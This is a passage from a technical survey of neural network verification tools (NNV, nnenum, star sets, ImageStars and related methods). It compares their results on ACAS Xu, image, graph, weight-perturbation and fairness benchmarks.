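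Tran and colleagues rewrote DeepZ and DeepPoly in Matlab so that they could plot the reachable sets side by side. Their version of DeepPoly has running times close to those of the star method, but it solves linear programs to bound the neurons, so these times are a poor guide to the original tool's speed.

A second experiment used five networks that recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. For one image of the digit 1, it measured the largest change to every pixel, on a normalised scale, under which each method could still prove that the answer stays the same. On a network with five hidden layers and 250 neurons, this was 0.0087 for the zonotope, 0.0095 for DeepPoly and 0.0101 for the star. On the two networks with a single hidden layer, all three methods gave identical values. This would be expected if the methods differ mainly because of errors that build up from layer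 to layer, although one image is weak evidence. On the smallest network, exact analysis reached at least 0.0058, compared with 0.0048 for the star, before running out of memory. On the other four, it hit the one-hour limit.

### All 45 networks

A year later, in the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues checked Properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks, giving each tool four cores of a desktop computer. The comparison now included Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and ReluVal, a complete tool from Columbia University that bounds the outputs with symbolic intervals and splits the input box where the bounds are too loose.

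| Method | Property 3: safe / unsafe / unknown | Total seconds | Property 4: safe / unsafe / unknown | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 / 3 / 0 | 28,454 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 42 / 3 / 0 | 19,466 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 8,470 |
| ReluVal | 42 / 3 / 0 | 416 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 27 |
| Exact stars | 42 / 3 / 0 | 1,371 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 470 |
| Over-approximate star | 29 / 0 / 16 | 52 | 32 / 0 / 13 | 19 |
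| DeepPoly | 19 / 0 / 26 | 72 | 0 / 0 / 45 | 7 |
| Zonotope | 2 / 0 / 43 | 3 | 1 / 0 / 44 | 5 |

Exact star analysis was now 21 times faster than Reluplex on Property 3 and 25 times faster on Property 4, using four cores instead of the 90 used the year before. For N₂,₁ and Property 3, for example, it took 54 seconds, compared with 52 seconds on 90 cores. The main change was a quick estimate of each neuron's range, which made many of the linear programs unnecessary.

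ReluVal was faster still, by a factor of 3 on Property 3 and 17 on Property 4. It dates from 2018, so Tran and colleagues could have included it in their 2019 comparison, which would have made the star method look less impressive. But ReluVal benefits from the small number of inputs, since splitting a box works much better in five dimensions than in the 784 of a digit image.

All the complete tools agree that N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ are the unsafe networks for both properties. These networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for a relatively long time, so repeating that advisory is not obviously wrong. Katz and colleagues had left these three networks out when they checked the two properties.

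In 2020 the over-approximate star method returned "unknown" for six cases that it had proved safe in 2019, and it is not clear why. DeepPoly also proved Property 3 for three networks on which the star method returned "unknown". This should not happen if both methods work as described, because the star method keeps all of DeepPoly's constraints and adds another. The exact results confirm that these networks are safe, so neither method gave a wrong answer, but the success rates seem to depend on implementation details as well as on the shape of the relaxation.

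The algorithm depends heavily on accurate bounds for each neuron. Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *NNV 2.0*, tested a variant that replaces some of the linear programs with rougher bounds. With all the linear programs, the over-approximate star proved Property 3 for 29 networks. Skipping a quarter of them reduced this to eight networks and saved only 3% of the time, and skipping half reduced it to two. Loose bounds enlarge the triangle of each unstable neuron, which loosens the bounds in the next layer too.

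### The 2026 rerun

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested the latest version of NNV on 20 instances each of Properties 3 and 4, with a limit of 900 seconds per instance. They compared it with the AI Verification Library, a commercial product from MathWorks, the maker of Matlab. For properties of this kind, the library can only compute interval bounds.

| Method | Property 3: safe / unsafe / unknown / timeout | Mean seconds | Property 4: safe / unsafe / unknown / timeout | Mean seconds |
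|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 8 / 3 / 0 / 9 | 58 | 9 / 3 / 0 / 8 | 84 |
| Over-approximate star | 10 / 3 / 7 / 0 | 0.69 | 9 / 3 / 8 / 0 | 0.90 |
| Star, half the linear programs | 1 / 2 / 17 / 0 | 0.30 | 1 / 2 / 17 / 0 | 0.30 |
| MathWorks library | 0 / 3 / 17 / 0 | 0.06 | 0 / 1 / 19 / 0 | 0.07 |

On Property 3, the incomplete method proved ten networks safe, more than the complete method did. The complete method timed out on at least two of those ten. It is guaranteed to give an answer only if there is no time limit. A timeout is as uninformative as an "unknown", and here each timeout took 15 minutes, while the incomplete method returned "unknown" in less than a second. The complete method's mean time of 58 seconds must exclude the timeouts. Counting each timeout as 900 seconds raises the mean for Property 3 to about 437 seconds.

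These timeouts probably come from a difference in how NNV ran, such as fewer parallel processes or a slower solver for the linear programs. They do not show that the problems are too hard for exact star analysis. The instances are probably the same as those for the first 20 networks in the 2020 tables, because the over-approximate star's results match except on the three violations, which the 2020 version left as "unknown". In 2020, exact analysis settled both properties for all 20 networks on four desktop cores, and the slowest took 399 seconds. In 2023, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also settled both properties for all 45 networks, on eight cores.

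Properties 1 and 2 are harder to verify because they cover a much larger range of inputs. On 16 cores, exact analysis in the C++ version by Antal and colleagues took an average of 279 seconds for Property 3 and 98 seconds for Property 4. It took nearly ten hours for Property 1 and more than twelve for Property 2, where it did not finish within 48 hours for three networks. Over-approximate star analysis took less than 40 minutes on average for each of Properties 1 and 2, but proved only some of the networks safe.

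Antal and colleagues also checked two properties for each of eight small networks that keep a drone hovering, and here exact analysis did much better. It proved nine of the 16 cases safe, found three unsafe and timed out on four. The over-approximate star finished every case within a minute and a half, usually within a few seconds, but proved none of them. Since a failed attempt takes so little time, it makes sense to try the over-approximation first and split only where it fails, which is roughly how nnenum works.

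## nnenum and faster path enumeration

For the first published version of nnenum, Bak and colleagues started from the exact star algorithm, which they call geometric path enumeration, and looked for ways to explore the same paths in less time. Bak added over-approximation later.

### The basic loop

The program keeps a waiting list of partly processed stars, each stored with the layer it has reached and the next neuron to process. The list starts with only the input set. In each round, the program takes one star off the list, applies the exact star algorithm to it for a single neuron, and puts the resulting one or two stars back.

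After a star passes through the last layer, the program checks whether it contains an unsafe output. If it does, the network is unsafe and the search stops. If the list empties first, the network is safe. Every round moves a star at least one neuron further, so the loop always ends. Each star that reaches the end corresponds to one path.

### Less work for the same paths

Bak and colleagues added their improvements one at a time and measured each on the 180 ACAS Xu cases (Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks), using a laptop with six cores and a limit of ten minutes per case. The table gives the running times in seconds for three of these cases. Each row includes the improvements from the rows above it.

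| Version | Property 1, N₁,₁ (safe) | Property 2, N₂,₇ (unsafe) | Property 3, N₁,₁ (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | over 600 | over 600 | 561 |
| Depth-first search | over 600 | 506 | 526 |
| Bounds instead of copies | 399 | 250 | 232 |
| Sample point | 166 | 85 | 116 |
| Zonotope filter | 159 | 96 | 80 |
| Bounds for a whole layer | 129 | 78 | 58 |
| Tightened zonotopes | 50 | 30 | 58 |
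| Twelve threads | 10 | 0.9 | 12 |

**Search order.** NNV takes all the stars through one layer before starting on the next, which is close to breadth-first search. Depth-first search always continues with the star that is furthest through the network, so it reaches complete paths early and can stop at the first violation. Switching to depth-first search raised the number of cases solved from about 90 to about 120, and all the additional cases were networks that violate Property 2. On one of them, N₂,₂, depth-first search took 0.7 seconds, while breadth-first search ran out of time. For a safe network, both orders have to explore every path, so the running time hardly changes. Depth-first search also needs much less memory to store the stars waiting to be processed.

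The first version found the possible signs of a neuron's input z by copying the star twice, adding z ≤ 0 to one copy and z ≥ 0 to the other, and checking whether either copy was empty. In *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), a talk on this work, Bak explains that unnecessary copying took up most of the running time. Computing the minimum and maximum of z instead, as NNV already did, roughly halved the running time. Most of the remaining time went into solving linear programs.

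The program needs only the signs of the minimum and maximum, not their exact values. The new version therefore stores a concrete sample point with every star and moves it through the network too. If z is 0.3 at this point, the maximum must be positive, so one linear program to find the minimum is enough. If the minimum is negative, the neuron is unstable; otherwise, the neuron is on everywhere. After a split, the stored point lies in one half, and the solution of the linear program that showed the split was needed becomes the sample point for the other.

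A zonotope filter often makes linear programs unnecessary. The tool encloses each star in a zonotope with the same centre and basis vectors, but keeps only an interval for each weight. A simple sum then gives the smallest and largest values of z over the zonotope. If both have the same sign, the neuron is stable over the zonotope and therefore over the star. Otherwise, the tool uses the sample point and a linear program as before. With this filter, it solved about 145 of the 180 cases.

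However, the filter barely helped with Property 1 and made the Property 2 case in the table slightly slower. This is because the zonotope ignores every cut. After many splits, it is much larger than the star inside it, so its range for z nearly always includes zero.

The program now computes bounds for all the neurons in a layer as soon as a star enters it. A neuron that is stable over the whole star is also stable over any piece that earlier neurons cut from it, so the program doesn't have to recompute that neuron's bounds for each piece. After a split, it recomputes bounds only for the neurons that might still be unstable.

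**Tightened zonotopes.** The zonotope cannot represent a cut exactly, but its intervals can often shrink. In the earlier example from Hylaa, both weights ranged from −1 to 1 and the cut added the constraint 0.09α₂ ≥ 0.02α₁. Since α₁ is at least −1, the interval for α₂ shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−2/9, 1]. This calculation needs no linear program.

Looking at one constraint at a time can miss ways to shrink the input intervals. In the small network from the previous section, the path with both neurons on requires α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0. Neither constraint alone shrinks the intervals, but together they imply α₁ ≥ 0. Bak and colleagues also tried linear programs that use all the constraints, which requires solving two per input after every split. These gave tighter zonotopes but took longer overall, even with only five inputs. With the one-constraint method, a single thread solved 166 of the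 180 cases.

The last version searches in parallel. Twelve threads work on separate parts of the waiting list, and a thread that runs out of work receives some from the others. It solved all 180 cases, the slowest in 408 seconds. Bak and colleagues describe it as the first method to verify all of them, each in under ten minutes on a standard laptop.

For unsafe networks, the gain depends partly on luck, since the search ends as soon as any thread finds a violation. The time for N₂,₇ fell from 30 seconds to 0.9, but for N₃,₆ it rose from 2 seconds to 5. The gain is more consistent for safe networks. For N₄,₂ and Property 2, which no tool in an earlier comparison had solved, one laptop thread took 655 seconds to explore 484,555 paths. A server with 48 cores explored the same paths in about 15 seconds.

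### Comparison with other tools

Bak and colleagues compared this version with NNV, Marabou and Neurify (the successor to ReluVal). The table shows how many of the 45 networks each tool could settle within ten minutes, for each property.

| Tool | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum, exact | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Neurify | 45 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Marabou | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 |
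| NNV, exact | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

nnenum's reported speedup of more than 100 times over NNV holds only for the hardest cases that NNV could finish. For Property 9, which applies to one network, nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576, although both explored 338,600 paths. For Property 3, nnenum took about 93 seconds in total for all 45 networks and NNV took about 1,740, a factor of about 19. The gain comes from the optimisations and the parallel search, not from replacing Matlab with Python, since NNV was about as fast as nnenum's breadth-first version or faster on Property 3.

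Neurify was much faster than nnenum on Property 1, usually by a factor of more than ten. This property allows the score for "clear of conflict" to rise as high as 1,500, but on N₁,₁, for example, the score never reaches 1. A very rough over-approximation is therefore enough to prove the property, while path enumeration still goes through every path. On the other three properties, nnenum was generally faster whenever the analysis took more than about two seconds. On Property 3 with N₃,₆, for example, nnenum took one second and Neurify took 151.

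The results for Properties 5 to 10 were also mixed. Neurify was faster than nnenum on most of them, taking one second for part of Property 6 compared with nnenum's 76. But on Property 9 Neurify took 393 seconds, more than four times as long as nnenum. ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich that combines over-approximation with an exact solver, took 318 seconds on Property 9, the only ACAS Xu property it supported at the time. It used a built-in strategy that first divides the inputs into 6,300 regions, and the 318 seconds don't include the time its developers spent finding that number.

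Property 7 was the hardest for nnenum because its input set is the network's entire input space. The program explored hundreds of millions of paths and took 99 minutes to find a violation, while Neurify took 13 minutes.

Enumeration sometimes beats over-approximation with refinement, even with hundreds of thousands of paths, but it wastes a lot of time when a rough estimate would do. Bak and colleagues also tried nnenum on image networks with thousands of neurons, where it worked only for small enough changes to the image. They concluded that enumeration was the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths grows too quickly.

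### From enumeration to refinement

Later in 2020, Bak combined the two approaches under the name execution-guided over-approximation. Bak (2021), in *nnenum*, describes and tests the main optimisations in the resulting tool. The tool first passes an over-approximate set through the network without splitting. If this set contains no unsafe output, the network is safe. Otherwise, the tool splits the set at a neuron and repeats the check on each piece.

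The small network from the previous section shows which paths this avoids. Its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose that outputs above 2.5 are unsafe. The true maximum is 2, and exact analysis explores four paths to establish it. A simple form of refinement works as follows:

1. Relax both neurons. The upper bound on y is 3, so this attempt fails.
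2. Split the first neuron. Where it is off, y is just ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which even a zonotope bounds by 2. This half is safe, so there is no need to split the second neuron here.
3. Where the first neuron is on, relaxing the second gives y ≤ 1 + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is 3 when both inputs are 1. This attempt fails too.
4. Split the second neuron in this half. Both pieces have an exact maximum of 2, so the network is safe.

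The program never visits the two paths on which the first neuron is off. If ten more unstable neurons came after these two, that one successful attempt could replace more than a thousand paths. If only outputs above 3.5 were unsafe, the first attempt would succeed and the program would visit no individual paths.

With the limit at 2.5, however, refinement checks five sets and exact analysis only four. In general, exploring P paths takes P − 1 splits, and refinement adds a failed attempt before each necessary split. In the worst case, refinement explores every path and checks 2P − 1 sets instead of P.

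Bak found that standard refinement made neural network verification slower. The main reason is that errors build up. Each relaxed neuron enlarges the set, so more neurons in later layers appear unstable, and relaxing these enlarges the set further. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues call the resulting unnecessary splits "ghost splits". Only the first neuron that appears unstable is certain to be unstable, because no neuron before it has been relaxed.

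Their study, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reused parts of Bak's code for a different problem, proving that a network and its compressed or retrained version give nearly the same outputs. Exact enumeration took a total of 54,390 seconds over nine test cases. Refinement that always split the first unstable neuron took 2,489 seconds, although it was slower than exact enumeration in some cases. Simplifying the linear programs reduced the total to 1,631 seconds.

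Teuber and colleagues then tried to predict how many splits each path would need before an over-approximation succeeded, so that the program could skip attempts that would fail. Using the largest number needed so far increased the total time to 19,191 seconds, presumably because it caused too many splits. Using one less than the previous path had needed reduced it slightly, to 1,553 seconds. The program would have taken 635 seconds if it had known the right number in advance, which suggests that much of the time still went into deciding where to split.

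nnenum reduces the cost of failed attempts by using several relaxations. In the tool's online documentation, Bak lists three types of zonotope, which are quick to compute, along with the slower but more accurate stars that use the triangle relaxation. The tool can also search for violations directly with standard methods for fooling neural networks, which avoids long enumerations like the one for Property 7.

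In the summer of 2020, at the first VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, the new version was the only tool to solve all 186 ACAS Xu cases, each in under ten seconds. Earlier that year, the exact version had needed up to 408 seconds for Properties 1 to 4 and 99 minutes for Property 7. Bak's documentation also describes the new version as one of the best tools on the competition's image networks.

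### Independent tests and limits

König's (2025) Leiden University thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared nnenum with four other CPU-based tools. The tools had to check whether small changes to an image could change a ReLU network's answer. The test included 2,500 cases with handwritten digits (MNIST) and 2,500 with small colour photographs (CIFAR). Each tool ran with default settings on one processor core, with 3 GB of memory and a one-hour limit per case.

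| Tool | Digits solved | Digits solved by no other tool | Photographs solved | Photographs solved by no other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |

On the digits, nnenum solved nearly as many cases as VeriNet, a tool from Imperial College London. With half an hour each, the two together solved 1,817 cases, slightly more than either did alone. König also analysed the 2022 competition and found that, on fully connected networks, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, each solved many cases that the other did not.

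The tool nnenum did badly on the photographs, probably partly because they have 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for the digits and five for ACAS Xu. Every input adds a weight to the star and a variable to each linear program. Teuber and colleagues found that the linear programs were about ten times slower with 64 inputs than with five. But input size may not be the only reason. König counted 972 photograph cases that at least one of these tools solved, and 946 of them were violations, so nnenum mainly failed to find counterexamples that other tools found. It also ran on a single core, which removed the advantage of its parallel search.

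Tools that run on graphics processors solved more cases in the same test. αβ-CROWN solved the most digit cases (2,247), and BaDNB solved the most photograph cases (2,332). The hardware is not equivalent, since a graphics processor is usually more expensive and works on one case at a time, while a processor with many cores can work on a different case on each core. Still, nnenum cannot use a graphics processor, and its splitting method only works for ReLU and other functions made of straight pieces.

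Another limitation is that nnenum does not guard against rounding errors, because Bak and colleagues knew of no linear programming solver that was both fast and safe against them. Such errors can matter in practice. In one case, Teuber and colleagues' solver returned drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. They therefore had an exact solver confirm that a branch was empty before discarding it.

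Bak's group has continued to develop nnenum, adding bounds similar to DeepPoly's and the option of using Gurobi, a commercial solver, instead of the free one, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). In 2026 the group reduced the memory nnenum needs for image networks and added some support for residual connections, which let data skip layers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list nnenum as an entrant in twelve sets of test problems, twice as many as in 2023. It still runs without a graphics processor, and it finished eleventh of thirteen. A newer tool from Bak's group, vibecheck, came second. It combines zonotopes and star sets with a search that runs on a graphics processor.

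## NNV on images, video, graphs and uncertain weights

Bak's group has mostly tried to make nnenum faster on ReLU networks. Johnson's group at Vanderbilt has extended NNV to more kinds of network, starting with image classifiers. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 neurons, while a network that classifies photographs can have 150,000 inputs and millions of neurons. Image classifiers also contain layers that the algorithms described so far do not cover.

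### ImageStars

Most image classifiers of this period are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by fixed numbers, then adds up the results and a bias. A pooling layer shrinks the image by replacing each small block of pixels with its average or maximum.

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapted the star set to convolutional networks. In an ImageStar, the centre and the basis vectors are images, each with a height, a width and one or more colour channels. The weights and the linear constraints on them work as they do in an ordinary star. Turning each image into a list of numbers would give an ordinary star representing the same set, but keeping the images lets the program run standard convolution code on them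 directly.

For example, a block of four pixels might have 2 and 4 + α in the top row and 0 and 3 in the bottom row, where α ranges from −2 to 2.

- Convolution: a filter with 1 and 1 in the top row, −1 and 0 in the bottom row and a bias of −1 gives 2 + (4 + α) − 0 − 1 = 5 + α.
- Average pooling gives (9 + α)/4.
- Max pooling gives 4 + α if α is at least −1, and 3 otherwise.

The first two results are linear in α, so the output is again an ImageStar and the analysis stays exact. The program applies the filter to the centre image with its bias and to each basis image without it.

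Max pooling is harder because different pixels can be the largest for different values of α. Exact analysis splits the star, here at α = −1. A block of four pixels can have four candidates for the maximum, so a layer with N output pixels can turn one star into up to 4ᴺ stars. The over-approximate algorithm keeps one star and adds a new weight β for the maximum, with the constraints β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

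This is looser than the triangle that NNV uses for ReLU because the upper limit is flat. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but β can be anything up to 6. The sloping limit β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α would also be sound, and on a plot of β against α it would allow only a fifth of the area that the flat limit does.

Large layers also take a long time to analyze. At 0.01 seconds per linear program, finding the exact range of every pixel in a 224 by 224 layer output with 32 channels would take about ten hours. NNV therefore first estimates the ranges from the intervals of the weights, then solves linear programs only for the pixels that the estimate leaves undecided.

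### Digits and photographs

Tran and colleagues first tested the method on three networks that recognise handwritten digits. They took 100 correctly classified images and made the brightest pixels nearly black. In the hardest setting, they changed about 25 of the 784 pixels in an average image, and each changed pixel could take any value from 0 to about 4 on a scale of 255. They compared the over-approximate ImageStar with their own version of DeepPoly. The times below appear to be totals for all 100 images.

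| Network | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by ImageStar | DeepPoly seconds | ImageStar seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65 | 71 | 54 | 119 |
| Medium | 38 | 88 | 3,148 | 2,462 |
| Large | out of memory | 99 | – | 1,523 |

Tran and colleagues' version of the zonotope method DeepZ verified none of the images, and it took 93 seconds on one example that the ImageStar finished in 0.74. This is weak evidence about zonotopes in general, because when they ran the original DeepZ program on a network for small colour photographs, the ImageStar verified only slightly more images, and DeepZ was faster on the larger input sets.

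The best-known experiment in the paper concerns VGG16 and VGG19, two networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each has more than 100 million parameters. Tran and colleagues took 20 photographs of bell peppers and used DeepFool, a standard attack, to find a small change to each photograph that makes the network misclassify it. They then checked the images

original + (l + δ) × change,  with 0 ≤ δ ≤ δₘₐₓ,

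where l is a fixed fraction of the attack, such as 0.96. For VGG16, they proved 17 of the 20 cases at every level from 0.96 to 0.98. For VGG19, they proved all 20 at 0.96 and 0.97, and 19 at 0.98. DeepPoly proved the same numbers.

The sets were extremely small. Each was a line segment with a single weight, δ, and δₘₐₓ was one or two ten-millionths. Even if the attack turned a black pixel white, that pixel's brightness would vary by only 0.00005 within the set, on a scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary image files store whole brightness levels, so they could not record the differences within a set. Running the network once on one image from the set would nearly always give the same answer as the proof.

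Even so, the analysis was sometimes slow. For one photograph, exact analysis of VGG16 took about 64 seconds at every level, but exact analysis of VGG19 took between 67 seconds and half an hour. At 98% of the attack, exact analysis showed that VGG19 misclassifies the pepper as a strawberry, while the over-approximation returned "unknown". Nearly all of the time went into the ReLU and max-pooling layers, which require linear programs, and very little went into convolution.

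Tran and colleagues write that all the methods they know, including their own, can handle large networks only for small input sets. Over-approximation avoids splitting, but it adds a basis image for every unstable neuron. The first ReLU layer of VGG19 has over three million neurons, and if just a hundred of them are unstable, the resulting star already takes up 2.4 GB of memory.

Larger disturbances are difficult even for much smaller networks. In OVAL21, a set of problems from the VNN-COMP competition, the task is to determine whether small changes to every pixel can alter the classification of small colour photographs. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried NNV on 30 such problems in 2023, finding violations in 11 and proving none safe. In 2026, Tumlin and colleagues found ten violations and also proved none safe. However, for a small network that classifies digits, they proved all 25 test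 images safe when every pixel could change by 8 on a scale of 255.

### Relaxed stars and segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a category, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. It first shrinks the image to extract its main features, then enlarges the result to full size. A verifier has to check thousands of pixel classifications at once, and the number of linear programs grows accordingly.

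In 2021, Tran and others introduced four relaxed star methods for these networks. The user chooses what fraction of the linear programs to skip, and NNV uses the quick interval estimate for the skipped neurons. The four methods differ in how they choose which neurons get a linear program: at random, by their estimated bounds, by the width of their range, or by the area of their ReLU triangle. Ranking by width and ranking by area can give different results. For example, a neuron whose input lies between −1 and 9 has a wider range than one whose input lies between −4 and 4, but its triangle has an area of 4.5, compared with 8.

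The number of proofs lost to the relaxation depends heavily on the problem. On ACAS Xu, skipping a quarter of the linear programs lost most of the proofs, and skipping all of them made the analysis more than 20 times faster but proved nothing. On 50 problems from reinforcement learning, Tumlin and colleagues skipped half of the linear programs and still got the same 32 proofs and 14 violations, in a little over half the time.

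Manzanas Lopez and colleagues included segmentation in NNV 2.0, the 2023 version. They tested two networks on one image of several handwritten digits, in which the attack could darken or brighten some of the pixels. NNV proved the classification of 97.2% of the pixels in 55 seconds for the first network, and 98.1% in seven seconds for the second. They give the number of attacked pixels as 150, but their other figures fit 50. The 2.8% left unproved for the first network is about 150 pixels in a 64 by 84 image, and they report about three unproved pixels for every attacked one.

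The percentages are also inflated because such images are mostly background. Intersection over union, a stricter measure, compares the proved region with the correct region for each category and averages the results. The two networks scored 57.8% and 72.8% on it.

NNV 2.0 also added support for two kinds of network for data that change over time. A recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier inputs. On three small networks that recognise speakers, NNV verified 56 of 60 cases, with sequences of up to 20 steps. A neural ODE replaces some layers with a differential equation, whose solution at a fixed time is the layer's output. NNV can analyse this equation with reachability methods for physical systems, similar to those that star sets came from. It verified five digit images for each of two such networks, in an average of 16 seconds for the smaller network and two minutes for the larger.

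### One template for every star

By 2026 the group had developed several more types of star as separate prototypes. Tumlin and colleagues combined them in NNV3 under a single definition, which keeps the structure of the star set and varies only the kind of object used for the centre and basis elements. In a VolumeStar, the centre and basis elements are videos or three-dimensional scans, which have one more dimension than an image for the frames or slices. All the types share the code for linear layers and ReLU, so supporting a new kind of data mainly requires writing code for the new layers.

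Tumlin and colleagues call their experiments "feasibility demonstrations" and kept them small enough for others to repeat them all within several hours. The results therefore show that each type of analysis runs, but give only a rough idea of how well it would work on larger problems.

The VolumeStar experiments used a network that classifies four-frame videos of handwritten digits. Every pixel in every frame could change by up to 1, 2 or 3 on a scale of 255. At each of the three levels, NNV3 proved seven of ten videos safe, in about 36 seconds on average, and returned "unknown" for the other three. Ten videos are too few to give a reliable rate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The videos are also very short, and each additional frame would add more pixels that can vary, which means more weights and basis videos to store.

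### Power grids

A graph neural network works on nodes joined by edges. In a power grid, the nodes are buses (the points where generators, consumers and lines connect) and the edges are transmission lines. Engineers compute a grid's voltages by solving a system of nonlinear equations, and a trained network can approximate the solution much faster. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphStar to check such approximations.

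In each layer, every node collects information from its neighbours. In the type of network called GINE, node v computes

zᵥ = sum over u of (hᵤ + W eᵤᵥ + b),

where u runs over v's neighbours and v itself, hᵤ holds the current data of node u, and eᵤᵥ holds the properties of the line between u and v, such as its conductance. W and b come from training. The result then passes through two ordinary layers with ReLU. GraphStar uses one star for the node data and another for the line data. Since the sum is linear, the program can add the two stars exactly, and the new star has the weights of both. Only ReLU makes the analysis inexact.

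On two standard sets of biological graphs, GraphStar proved networks robust at disturbance levels where CORA, a reachability toolbox begun by Matthias Althoff, failed. Tumlin and colleagues also obtained the first guarantees for GINE networks in which both node and line data are uncertain. For NNV3, they tested three types of network on a standard 24-bus power grid, with ten operating situations for each. They varied the power at the buses by 0.00001 to 0.01 and checked whether each predicted voltage stayed within its limits. At each level, some voltages could remain unproved, either because NNV3 found a violation or because the over-approximation was too loose.

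Tumlin and colleagues describe a node star with one weight for each type of data, shared by all the buses. If the program follows this description, the power at every bus would rise and fall together, and the proofs would not cover independent measurement errors. Covering such errors at 24 buses, with two power values each, would require 48 weights instead of two.

### Errors in the weights

The methods so far handle uncertain inputs to a fixed network. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the input and computes the outputs the network can produce if each uncertain weight lies anywhere in a given interval. Weights can vary because some chips store them in analog components whose values differ slightly from one device to the next. Hardware faults or attackers can also alter stored weights.

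(In this part, "parameters" means the trained numbers in the network and "weights" the variables of the star.) Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x = 2 by a parameter 0.5 + α, where α is at most 0.01 in size. The result is 1 + 2α, which is linear, so a star describes it exactly. If the input is also uncertain, say 2 + β with β at most 0.1 in size, the result is

(0.5 + α)(2 + β) = 1 + 2α + 0.5β + αβ.

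The product αβ is not linear, so ModelStar replaces it with a new weight that can take any value from −0.001 to 0.001. This is sound but loses the product's dependence on α and β. This loss occurs whenever errors affect more than one layer, because errors in the first layer make the input to the next one uncertain. The method then proves fewer cases, according to *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)* in VeriVITAL's online documentation for the tool.

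Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on 100 images, using a digit-classification network with five hidden layers. They let every parameter in the fourth layer vary by 0.2% of the difference between that layer's largest and smallest parameters. ModelStar proved that the network still classifies 69 of the images correctly, while an earlier method by Weng and others proved this for 13. The comparison shows how tight each method's analysis is. Images without a proof are undecided, so the network may still classify the 31 that ModelStar did not prove correctly.

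Storing each parameter with 8 bits introduces an error of about 0.2%. But an 8-bit version of the network would normally round every layer, and the test varied only one layer at a time, so the 69 proofs do not certify such a version. A simpler way to check the effect of rounding is to run the rounded network on the same image. ModelStar is more useful where the errors are unknown in advance, as with analog chips.

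### Fairness

The same methods can check whether a network treats similar people alike. Tumlin and colleagues tested this with census data and two small networks. The check for counterfactual fairness changes only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and tests whether the network's decision stays the same. The check for individual fairness also lets the person's other numerical data vary by up to ε. The table gives the percentage of people for whom NNV3 proved that the decision cannot change, and the average time per person.

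| Network | Attribute only | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 + 8 neurons | 89% (0.8 s) | 87% (0.9 s) | 69% (2.2 s) | 22% (5.5 s) |
| 50 neurons | 87% (0.7 s) | 86% (2.6 s) | 71% (21.8 s) | 27% (98.7 s) |

A verifier is hardly necessary for the first column, because if an attribute has two values, one can run the network on both and compare the outputs. Reachability analysis becomes useful once other data vary continuously, but the running time then rises quickly. At ε = 0.10, verifying a network with only 50 hidden neurons takes over a minute and a half per person.

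A low score at large ε is also hard to interpret, because a different decision may be reasonable if income, age and working hours all change enough. Since the method checks one person at a time, it cannot detect unequal outcomes between groups, such as a lower approval rate for women. Tumlin and colleagues plan to add group fairness.

### Probabilistic verification

For networks that are too large for any of these methods, NNV3 offers a statistical guarantee. It uses conformal inference, a technique that turns the errors observed on a random sample into a limit on future errors. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes the procedure:

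1. Choose a probability distribution over the input set, draw random inputs from it and run the network on them.
2. Train a surrogate, a much simpler network, to imitate the original on these inputs.
3. Compute the surrogate's reachable set with stars.
4. Draw a fresh set of inputs for calibration and run both networks on each. For each input, divide the surrogate's error in every output by a typical error for that output, and record the largest result as the input's score.
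5. Sort the scores and pick one near the top. Enlarge the surrogate's reachable set in every direction by the error that this score allows.
6. Check whether the enlarged set contains an unsafe output.

Tumlin and colleagues applied this to TinyYOLO, an object-detection network. They checked three of the 72 properties in a competition problem set, using 9,230 calibration inputs for each. All three held, and each took about two minutes to check with a graphics processor. The guarantee has 99.9% coverage, meaning that a new random input has at least a 99.9% probability of producing an output inside the enlarged set. It also has 99.9% confidence, meaning that there was at most a 0.1% chance of drawing calibration inputs so unrepresentative that the coverage is lower.

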